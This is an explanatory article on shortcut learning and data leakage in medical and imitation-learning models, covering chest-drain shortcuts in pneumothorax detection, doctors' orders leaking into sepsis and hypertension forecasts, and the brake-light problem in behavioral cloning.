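A performance gap like this doesn't prove that a network uses the drain, because undrained cases might simply be harder. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. Rueckel and colleagues recorded sizes in the Munich data. Among the one-sided cases, the pneumothorax was less than 1 cm wide in 40% of those with drains and 41% of those without, and more than 2 cm wide in 28% and 32%, respectively. Both algorithms did worse on the undrained cases even though these were no smaller.

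They also ran a more direct test by varying the controls. The earlier algorithm's AUROC was as high as 0.856 when distinguishing drained cases from undrained controls, but it did no better than guessing when distinguishing undrained cases from drained controls. Size can't explain this result, because it depends on whether the controls have drains.

The final algorithm was less biased, probably because of how the researchers labelled its training images. For every pneumothorax, someone had outlined the detached lung edge, and the algorithm learned to locate this edge as well as to classify the image. The earlier algorithm had outlines for only 47% of its positive images. The final one was trained on fewer images, about 75,000 instead of 112,000, but they came from more hospitals, which may account for some of the improvement. Researchers can use outlines without knowing in advance which misleading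 objects the images contain.

Graf and colleagues' model also used outlines, along with a network that classified images cropped to the lungs. Cropping to the right area is not enough by itself, since another of their networks used only patches from the tops and bottoms of the lungs and its AUROC still fell by 6% on undrained cases. The combined model had almost no gap, which is encouraging, but the test set had only 39 undrained cases.

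### Recalibrating each group

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) set up their CheXpert training data so that 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain, compared with 25% of the controls. The test set contained 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease.

A standard fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned images, where the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and the controls did not. On misaligned images, where only the controls had drains, its AUROC was 0.226. The network therefore gave the higher score to the patient with a drain and no pneumothorax in about 77% of the misaligned pairs.

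A network can score this low without any fault in its training. In these data, a drain multiplies the odds of disease by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the absence of one divides them by 3. A network might separate cases from controls with an AUROC of 0.73 using the lungs alone, and combine this evidence with the drain exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. If the evidence from the lungs, measured in log odds, is normally distributed with equal spread in cases and controls, this network would score about 0.99 on aligned images and 0.12 on misaligned ones. So even with only 75% alignment, the drain can easily outweigh weak evidence from the lungs.

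Kina and Petersen propose to correct the scores after training. A network is calibrated if, among images to which it gives a probability of 0.7, 70% have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate each group to its own prevalence, meaning the share of the group that has the disease. If r is the original probability, π the prevalence in the image's group and π* a reference prevalence that is the same for both groups, the corrected probability is

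r′ = (π*/π)r ÷ [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

The formula is easier to follow in odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

new odds = old odds × odds of π* ÷ odds of π

Dividing by the group's own odds removes the part of the network's prediction that comes from the drain alone, and multiplying by the reference odds then gives both groups the same prior odds. This is the standard correction for label shift, applied to each group separately.

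Suppose that half the training images show a pneumothorax. The prevalence is then 75% among drained images and 25% among undrained ones. With a reference prevalence of 50%, the correction divides the odds by 3 for drained images and multiplies them by 3 for undrained ones. A drained patient's score of 0.70 drops to 0.44, while an undrained patient's score of 0.50 rises to 0.75, which reverses their order. Two patients with the same drain status keep their order. The choice of reference prevalence changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

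The researchers supplemented the formula with a separate correction curve for each group, because a network's probabilities are rarely exact. They fitted the curves on validation images, weighted so that cases and controls counted equally. This raised the misaligned AUROC from 0.226 to 0.73 and lowered the aligned one from 0.995 to 0.73. They also tested two medical image networks without changing the encoder, the main part of the network, which turns an image into a list of features. A small final part, the classification head, turns these features into a score.

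| Network | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen encoder | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen encoder | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

The correction went too far with the frozen encoders. Undrained cases now ranked above drained controls more often than drained cases ranked above undrained controls, though both rates were still well above 0.5.

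Kina and Petersen conclude that the reliance on drains lies mainly in the classification head, and that the encoder's features still contain the evidence of disease. The recalibration strongly supports the second conclusion. It uses only the final score and the drain status, so it could not have brought both AUROCs to 0.73 unless the score already contained information about the lungs, which the drain had outweighed. The first conclusion is also secure for the frozen encoders, because only the head was trained on the biased data. It is less certain for the DenseNet, whose encoder was trained on those data too. Training with fewer drains might have given that encoder better features for detecting collapsed lungs, and correcting the score cannot show what the encoder failed to learn.

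The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A second network could detect this, and Graf and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.977 for standard chest tubes, but a mistake can make the score much less accurate. If the detector misses the drain in the example above, the correction multiplies the odds by 3 instead of dividing them by 3, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.88 when it should fall to 0.44. Drain labels were also a weak point in the experiment, because Kina and Petersen had to predict many of them with a detector that scored 0.84 on 60 test images, although they kept only the images with confident predictions.

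### A gap of 0.028

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026) seems to contradict these results. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues froze the image encoder of MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and medical text, and trained a simple classifier on top of it with CXR14. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028.

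Pedersen and colleagues divided both cases and controls by whether they had a drain, so each AUROC seems to compare patients with the same drain status. A network that raised the score of every patient with a drain by the same amount would not change the ranking within each group, so this test would show no gap.

The overall AUROC of 0.839 can be used to estimate the average for the other pairs, where only one image shows a drain. Based on the number of images in each group, the case and the control have the same drain status in about half of all pairs. Only the case has a drain in 34% of pairs, and only the control does in 17%. To give the overall figure, these mixed pairs must average about 0.85. Both kinds could be close to 0.85, which would suggest that the model doesn't rely on drains. But 0.92 where only the case has a drain and 0.70 where only the control does would fit equally well.

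The drain labels may also be unreliable. Another network labelled the controls and reported a drain in 46% of them, compared with the 12.7% that Rueckel and colleagues found in Munich. The two sets of patients differ, but when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Such errors mix the groups, which tends to reduce any difference between them.

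*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested six networks of this type without further training. Each image was classified by whether the network placed it closer to a phrase naming the disease or to "Chest No Findings". Five of the six networks, including MedCLIP, scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains, on a scale based on precision and recall. That scale is not comparable with the AUROC, so the two studies together don't establish how large MedCLIP's gap is. Pedersen and colleagues still see signs of a shortcut, because the classifier's confidence for different groups diverged only in the later layers, where small objects such as drains usually start to matter. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local detail, so it might produce the same pattern.

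### When every case has a drain

Recalibration by group requires some undrained cases and some drained controls. If every case has a drain and no control does, the prevalence is 100% in the drained group and 0% in the undrained group, and the formula divides by zero.

In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied this situation in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen X-ray encoder, using 576 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. They then penalized the classifier during training when its score depended on the direction in the features that separates images with drains from images without, which closed most of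 the gap.

In another version, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the misleading features without any drain labels. It picked out tubes, as well as heart monitor leads, printed text and image borders. In several cases, penalising a group of these features matched or exceeded the result of balanced training. The method still relied on information from outside the biased data, because the images used to find the directions were balanced across drain and disease, and the researchers chose the settings by the worst group's accuracy on labelled validation images. Balanced training itself got only 56% right in the worst group, so matching it is not enough to make a usable detector.

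In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician told a coding agent that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The agent trained a drain detector on a small public data set, used it to label drains in CXR14, and then balanced the training images and penalised features that revealed the drain. On images without drains, the AUROC rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.817 to 0.861 in one and from 0.701 to 0.898 in a collection from a hospital in Nagoya. The share of false alarms that were on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence.

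At its default threshold, the new model detects 68% of pneumothoraces in images without drains and 55% in images with them. In its instructions for clinicians, the agent recommends the model for emergency screening and for checks after procedures, before a drain is inserted, and advises against using it on patients who already have one.

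## Sepsis alarms and hypertension forecasts that read doctors' orders

A chest drain appears on an X-ray only after a doctor has diagnosed the collapsed lung. Written hospital records contain many similar traces, because doctors order tests and drugs once they suspect an illness. A model that receives these orders can pick out the patients doctors already suspect are ill. Its forecasts look accurate on past records but tell doctors little they don't already know.

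Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. The part of the causal diagram that matters here is a chain:

sepsis → doctor's suspicion → orders for tests and antibiotics

The orders are a consequence of the target, but only by way of somebody who has recognised it.

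### Cutting the record at the first order

Epic Systems' medical record software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to a figure from its chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The company's Epic Sepsis Model gives hospital patients a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, is a weighted sum of features from the patient's record, including whether the patient has received antibiotics.

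Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this version on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cutoff and calculated how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual cutoff is when a patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. They then tried earlier cutoffs, the strictest of which was the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how ill a patient is).

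| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis. Before there was any sign of treatment, the model did no better than chance at predicting which ones, so its flags at that stage did not help doctors identify who was at risk.

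The usual cutoff is too late because doctors don't wait for patients to meet the criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of the four orders before that point. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, and the model could use it during that time.

The researchers also used each order alone as the cutoff. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores before the blood culture order and 0.61 for scores before the fluid order. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the culture cutoff removes most of the scores that reflect their suspicion. The fluid cutoff had little effect because doctors ordered fluids in fewer than 30% of cases, typically a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria.

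Removing antibiotics from the model's inputs would not fully solve this. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* points out that doctors may order certain tests only after examining a patient and becoming suspicious, and that several studies have linked the mere availability of such a test to illness. A recorded lactate result, even a normal one, shows that someone was worried.

### The effect of a shorter record

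An earlier cutoff also gives the model less data. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. Even a model that never used doctors' suspicions might therefore do worse with the earlier cutoff.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders recorded at the first sign of treatment. The model did worse with the earlier cutoff in all five, although the gap was smaller where more data was available. They also built a baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Moving the cutoff from when the criteria were met to the first sign of treatment lowered the baseline's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's from 0.62 to 0.47.

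The baseline model lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of Epic's fall came from the earlier and shorter record, and the other 0.06 from its use of orders. The researchers also attribute the fall to both causes. The estimate may understate the role of human judgement, since nursing scores can reflect a nurse's concern.

Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, because a longer record has more chances to contain a high score. Suppose the scores are random numbers, and a patient with sepsis has one score before the cutoff while a patient without sepsis has three. The patient with sepsis then has the highest of the four scores only a quarter of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

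At Michigan, half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If the researchers counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, as seems likely, this difference lowered both AUROCs with earlier cutoffs. The difference in length of stay raised the figure of 0.87, because sepsis patients stayed for a median of 268 hours. With random scores and stays of 268 and 86 hours, the AUROC would be 268/354, or about 0.76. Successive scores for a real patient are similar, so the true effect is much smaller. The same mismatch affected the baseline model, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than any single figure.

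The same mismatch can do harm during training. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes it as a common leak, in which developers use ill patients' records up to the onset of illness but everyone else's up to discharge. The time since admission, or an event that typically comes shortly before discharge, then helps the model identify who stayed well.

### Epic's reply and the trials

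Epic did not dispute the numbers. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and published benefits for patients. These included antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use, and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis.

The 40 minutes closely matches the result of a randomized trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis covered 598 patients. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for 285 of them, and the system silenced the alerts for the other 313. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, with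 a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said that validation studies measure how well a model does, not whether a physician does better with its help.

The evidence for the 44% figure is weaker. It comes from Cull and colleagues (2023), who compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff looked harder for sepsis once the alerts arrived, they would have found more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no patient did better.

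*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports another before-and-after comparison, covering 101,138 encounters in one health system. After the model became visible to clinicians, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% predicted by models trained on the earlier period. The comparison had no simultaneous control group. Sepsis also became less common, so the patients or the way doctors recorded their illnesses may have changed for other reasons.

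The MetroHealth trial and the Michigan study are compatible. A lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of the Michigan sepsis cases. If a score rises because a doctor ordered a lactate test, the alert may still arrive before anyone orders antibiotics, and it may prompt a busy team to order them sooner. The trial measured this kind of benefit, but it didn't test whether the alarm could find patients nobody suspected of having sepsis, which is what hospitals would expect from an early warning.

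### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions about the features), and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using the same kind of time cut. Dutta and colleagues did the same on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group.

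| Model and hospitals | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan (Kamran and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version 2, Michigan (Wong and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Version 2, Oregon (Wong and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Version 2, Emory (Wong and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Wong and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
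| Version 2, Mass General Brigham, before cultures or antibiotics (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.89 | No decrease |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham, before lactate tests (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Version 2 depends far less on doctors' orders, although its features still include the drugs that patients have received. It outperformed version 1 on the same patients at all four sites that Wong and colleagues studied.

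However, part of the difference from the 2024 result comes from the choice of patients. Kamran and colleagues studied only people admitted to hospital. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a model can easily score a septic patient higher than someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.75, even without the time cut.

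The fall to 0.75 before lactate tests is harder to interpret. It does not fit Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, and it came with a rise in a measure of the model's precision, from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could occur if this comparison mainly kept patients who eventually had a lactate test, since they are sicker on average and more of them have sepsis. The drop would then be weak evidence of whether the model uses the order.

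Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at Tufts Medicine without retraining it on local records. They scored each patient by a single highest value, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead tested at every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

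Most patients without sepsis at Tufts went home within a few hours, so they had little time to produce a high score. At Michigan, where stays were longer, using a single highest score probably had the opposite effect. Retraining on local data may also matter, because Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 when they judged individual predictions over eight hours.

By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues' paper.

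### When the orders define the target

Michigan researchers had already objected to Epic's definition of sepsis. One of them calls a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise" in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic trained version 2 on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires failing organs and a suspected infection. Databases don't record suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from orders for both a culture and antibiotics.

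This makes the doctors' orders part of the target. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed has no culture or antibiotics, and so is labeled as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only cases that eventually received treatment. A model trained on these labels learns to predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis. An earlier cutoff doesn't change that, because it removes scores without changing the labels. An early warning could most help patients whose sepsis doctors would otherwise miss, but these data don't record their sepsis.

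An alarm can also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, after which the patient may meet the definition of sepsis and the alarm is counted as correct. This could have raised the alarm's measured performance in Wong and colleagues' study, where it was in use, although the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. It could not have affected the results at Mass General Brigham or Tufts, where staff did not see the scores.

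Patients may also meet the definition later than doctors would want to start treatment. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 typically gave 3.4 hours of warning before patients met the same definition. Doctors on a ward may recognise sepsis later than doctors reading a prepared summary, so a 3.4-hour warning could still help them. But a developer who measures warning time only from the definition can't tell whether it would.

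Changing the target can show how much the orders matter. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, recommends that when local practice partly determines the labels, researchers repeat the test with definitions that leave out antibiotics. If the model's accuracy drops sharply, it was probably predicting what doctors do.

### Blood-pressure drugs before the diagnosis

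With hypertension, or high blood pressure, months can pass between recognition and diagnosis. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) used records covering almost the whole population of Maine. They trained a model on 2013 records from 823,627 people to predict who would first be diagnosed with hypertension in 2014. They then tested it on 680,810 people, using 2014 records to predict 2015 diagnoses. The AUROC on this later data was 0.870, whereas earlier models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The model was already in use in Maine when the study appeared.

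Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, looked at the feature ranking in the study's appendix. Five of the six most important features were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

Ye and colleagues had excluded everyone with an earlier diagnosis code for hypertension, but not people who were already taking drugs for it. The diagram has two branches:

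high blood pressure → doctor's recognition → prescription

high blood pressure → doctor's recognition → diagnosis code

If the prescription reaches the database in one year and the diagnosis code in the next, the model can "predict" the code from the prescription. It is then predicting that a diagnosis the doctor has already made will be recorded, so the doctor doesn't need the forecast. Testing on a later year doesn't expose the problem, because codes lag behind prescriptions in that year too.

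The critics raised this as a possibility but did not measure its effect. Some people take these drugs for other reasons, such as heart failure, and may develop hypertension later. Age also explains part of the high score. Nearly 60% of the people in the test were under 35, and few of them were likely to develop hypertension. Among those aged 65 and over, the AUROC was only 0.744.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much leakage it would take to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that a model without the drugs would score 0.77, that 2% of the people who don't get a diagnosis take one of them, and that the model ranks everyone on the drugs above everyone else. Let p be the share of future cases who already take a drug. A case on the drugs always ranks above a person who isn't on them, and the order is right 77% of the time when both people take a drug or neither does:

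AUROC = 0.98p + 0.77 × [0.02p + 0.98(1 − p)]

This reaches 0.87 when p is about 0.48, so nearly half of the new diagnoses would have to be in people already on treatment. A smaller share would explain only part of the improvement. Ye and colleagues could have settled this by retesting the model without those patients, as the critics suggested when they asked for a corrected figure. The journal invited the study's corresponding author to reply but received no response.

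The critics did measure the effect of a leak in other data. They predicted which patients with COVID-19 would enter intensive care, with and without mechanical ventilation as a feature. Patients usually go on a ventilator only after they enter intensive care. Removing this feature cut the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, from 0.49 to 0.17.

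### A rule for legitimate features

Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich (2011), in *Leakage in Data Mining*, gave the rule that a forecast may use a feature only if that feature is observable before the target. This rule excludes ventilation from a forecast of intensive care and the agent's fee from a valuation made before the sale.

However, the rule would miss both problems in this section if it were applied to the recorded dates. A prescription from 2013 comes before a diagnosis code from 2014, and most of the antibiotic orders at Michigan came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The rule excludes these prescriptions and orders only if the target is the illness itself, which began before the doctor responded to it. No database records when a person's blood pressure first became too high, so a developer has to use the earliest sign that somebody had noticed. Kamran and colleagues did this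 for sepsis by using whichever of four kinds of order came first.

For hypertension, the first prescription can serve as that sign. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026) followed 13,519 men without hypertension for ten years and counted a man as a new case when a pharmacy dispensed a drug for it. Because these drugs defined the target, they could not reveal it in advance. The AUROC was about 0.77, within the range of the older models. This result is only loosely comparable with Maine's because the forecast covered ten years and the sample was all male, but it is a more believable figure for a forecast that starts with healthy people.

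Recorded times need checking too, because they don't always show when information became available. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a flag that marks a diagnosis as present when the patient was admitted. Coders add the flag after assigning the diagnosis codes, which become final only after discharge, so a developer would be wrong to assume that the hospital knew about every flagged diagnosis on the first day. The researchers recommend using the time when the system stored each item, fixing the moment of prediction in advance, and asking clinicians whether each feature would be known by then.

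### Can statistics reveal a leak?

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that finding it requires understanding how the features affect the outcome over time. They are right when a table has no dates and there is no outside knowledge to draw on, because the correlation between ventilation and intensive care is the same whichever comes first. Removing ventilation made their model much worse, but removing a legitimate feature such as age could do the same. A large drop in performance shows that the model relies on a feature, but somebody still has to work out whether that feature would be available when the prediction is made.

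Yet a statistic, the ranking of features by importance, helped the critics find the problem in the hypertension study, because they recognised the drug names in it. Ramadan and colleagues found a similar problem when they predicted deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. Their three models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, but the strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which are clearly not early warnings.

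Other entries in a ranking are easy to miss if a reader checks only for alarming diagnoses. In one of the three models, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code. The researchers suggest that staff record such a minor problem only when a patient is fairly stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

People can also misinterpret a feature ranking. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* lists antibiotics among the top features of a model for intensive care patients. The study treats the connection between such features and the definition of sepsis as a sign of "good interpretability", but that connection should have prompted a check for leakage.

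Deleting the top feature and testing again is not a reliable check either, because related features can replace it. Ye and colleagues explain that once their algorithm has used one feature, it gives much less importance to others that carry the same information. If a developer removed lisinopril, the model could rely more on enalapril, a closely related drug, and the score might hardly change. The developer would have to remove all the blood-pressure drugs at once. Ye and colleagues' model used 98 kinds of prescription, so identifying those drugs requires someone who knows what each one is for.

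A time cut avoids much of this work because it removes everything recorded after a chosen moment, including columns that nobody thought to question. It is a statistical test, but it depends on accurate times and on a medical judgement about which orders show suspicion. It also differs from the comparisons between environments described earlier, which look for unstable features. If doctors in every hospital order cultures for the patients they suspect are ill, the relation between order and illness may be the same everywhere, and those comparisons will not detect the problem.

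### How common leakage is

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, a public collection of records from the same Boston hospital, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something within a single hospital stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay. According to MIMIC's documentation, staff assign these codes after discharge. The researchers suspect that the problem is at least as common in private data, which outsiders can't examine, but they have no evidence on this.

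The broadest count covers leakage of every kind, including simple errors such as putting the same cases in both the training and test data. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews in which researchers had found errors in their own fields, and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The journal version (2023) gives 294. Their running list, on a Princeton University web page of the same title, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024.

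The list covers only fields where someone has looked for errors, so it does not show what share of all studies is affected. Most of the fields are medical. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to medicine's greater effort to check published work. They suspect the true total is far higher, because researchers who search a field systematically often find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

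## The brake light in imitation learning

A sepsis model can rely on the decisions of doctors who have already noticed the illness. In imitation learning, an expert's decisions are instead the target. A model learns to predict what the expert does in each situation, then takes the expert's place. The simplest form, behavioral cloning, is ordinary training on recorded pairs of observation and action, such as a picture from a car's camera and what the driver did with the pedals. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation.

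*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses two hypothetical driving models to illustrate what can go wrong. One receives pictures of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same pictures with the dashboard masked. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the first model has learned to brake only when the light is on.

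The light passes a check for leakage, because it is visible before the model has to act.

### Frame by frame

Suppose the car takes ten pictures a second and the driver chooses an action after each one. The brake light in a picture is then a consequence of the previous action, a tenth of a second earlier, not of the action the model has to predict. The light still predicts that action, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking.

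A pedestrian steps into the road at frame 100 and is clear of it by frame 130. The model follows the rule "brake if the light is on".

| Frame | Pedestrian ahead | Light, human driving | Human's action | Light, model driving | Model's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | No | Off | Drives on | Off | Drives on |
| 100 | Yes | Off | Brakes | Off | Drives on |
| 101 to 129 | Yes | On | Brakes | Off | Drives on |
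| 130 | No | On | Drives on | Off | Drives on |

On the recording, the rule is wrong at frame 100, when the driver has started braking but the light is still off, and at frame 130, when the driver has released the brake but the light is still on. With one such stop a minute, that is 2 errors in 600 frames, or 0.3%. The first error lasts only a tenth of a second, because the driver's braking has switched the light on by frame 101. When the model drives, only its own braking can switch the light on, so the light stays off and the model never brakes.

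A model that detects pedestrians can do worse than the light rule on recordings and still drive far better. If it gets a random 2% of frames wrong, it makes 12 errors a minute, six times as many as the light rule. But when it drives, a missed frame usually delays braking by only a tenth of a second.

Giving the model both signals doesn't solve the problem. With the light off, the human brakes in 1 frame out of 570, or odds of 1 to 569. If the model's pedestrian detection is right 98% of the time, detecting a pedestrian multiplies these odds by 0.98/0.02 = 49. That raises the probability of braking to only 8%, so a model can minimize its errors on the recordings by never starting to brake, even when it detects a pedestrian.

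### A shift that the model causes

When the model takes over the driving, the only change is in who chooses the actions. The brake light and the pedestrians behave as before. This differs from the estate agent example, where someone outside the model changes the equation for the fee. In the recordings, the light was on because a human had seen a reason to brake, so it carried information about the road. Once the model is in control, the light carries information only about the model's own last action.

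*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the difference using probabilities. A driver is almost certain to be braking if the light is on, but switching the light on by hand leaves the chance of braking at its usual low level. In the example above, these probabilities are 97% and 5%.

Testing on new recordings doesn't expose the fault, because a human is driving in those too. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) likewise argues that the fault is not overfitting, because the error is low on both training and validation data.

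### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned by trial and error. In one version of each task, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the extra number, or no digit was added to the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

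All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations with almost no error. The task scores of policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same scores, or never reached them. In Pong, adding the previous action improved the predictions but lowered the score.

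*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also cites driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained the same network with and without the car's own past positions and tested it in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

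The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favor the network that predicted less accurately.

Statistical tests on the demonstrations could not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the current one, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two variables the expert actually used. A standard test for causes measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. Each of the three added less than 0.03 bits, because the car's current state follows exactly from its previous state and action. The test would therefore have ruled out all three as causes.

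### Two remedies from 2019

De Haan and colleagues therefore let the model act, or asked the expert more questions. Both methods start by training a single network to work with any subset of the features. At each training step, the researchers switched off a random subset and gave the network an input marking which features remained. This gives one candidate policy for every subset.

In the first method, each candidate policy controls the car or robot for a whole episode. A regression on the policies' total rewards estimates which features help, and the search then favors subsets with those features. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is already on would score badly once it drove. This method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes and improved scores in all three Atari games.

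The second method queries the expert about what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most. It needed far fewer answers than DAgger, an older method that repeatedly queries the expert about situations the model's own actions have led to and retrains the model on the answers. DAgger took hundreds of queries to do well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, however, expert queries didn't help.

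The brake-light example shows why an expert's labels are so valuable. Suppose the faulty model drives for a minute in a simulator and an expert labels every frame. In the 30 frames with a pedestrian ahead, the light is off and the label is "brake". Adding this minute to the human's minute raises the odds of braking when the light is off from 1:569 to 31:1,139. Seeing a pedestrian multiplies these odds by 49, which gives a 57% probability of braking, so the best rule now brakes for a pedestrian even when the light is off.

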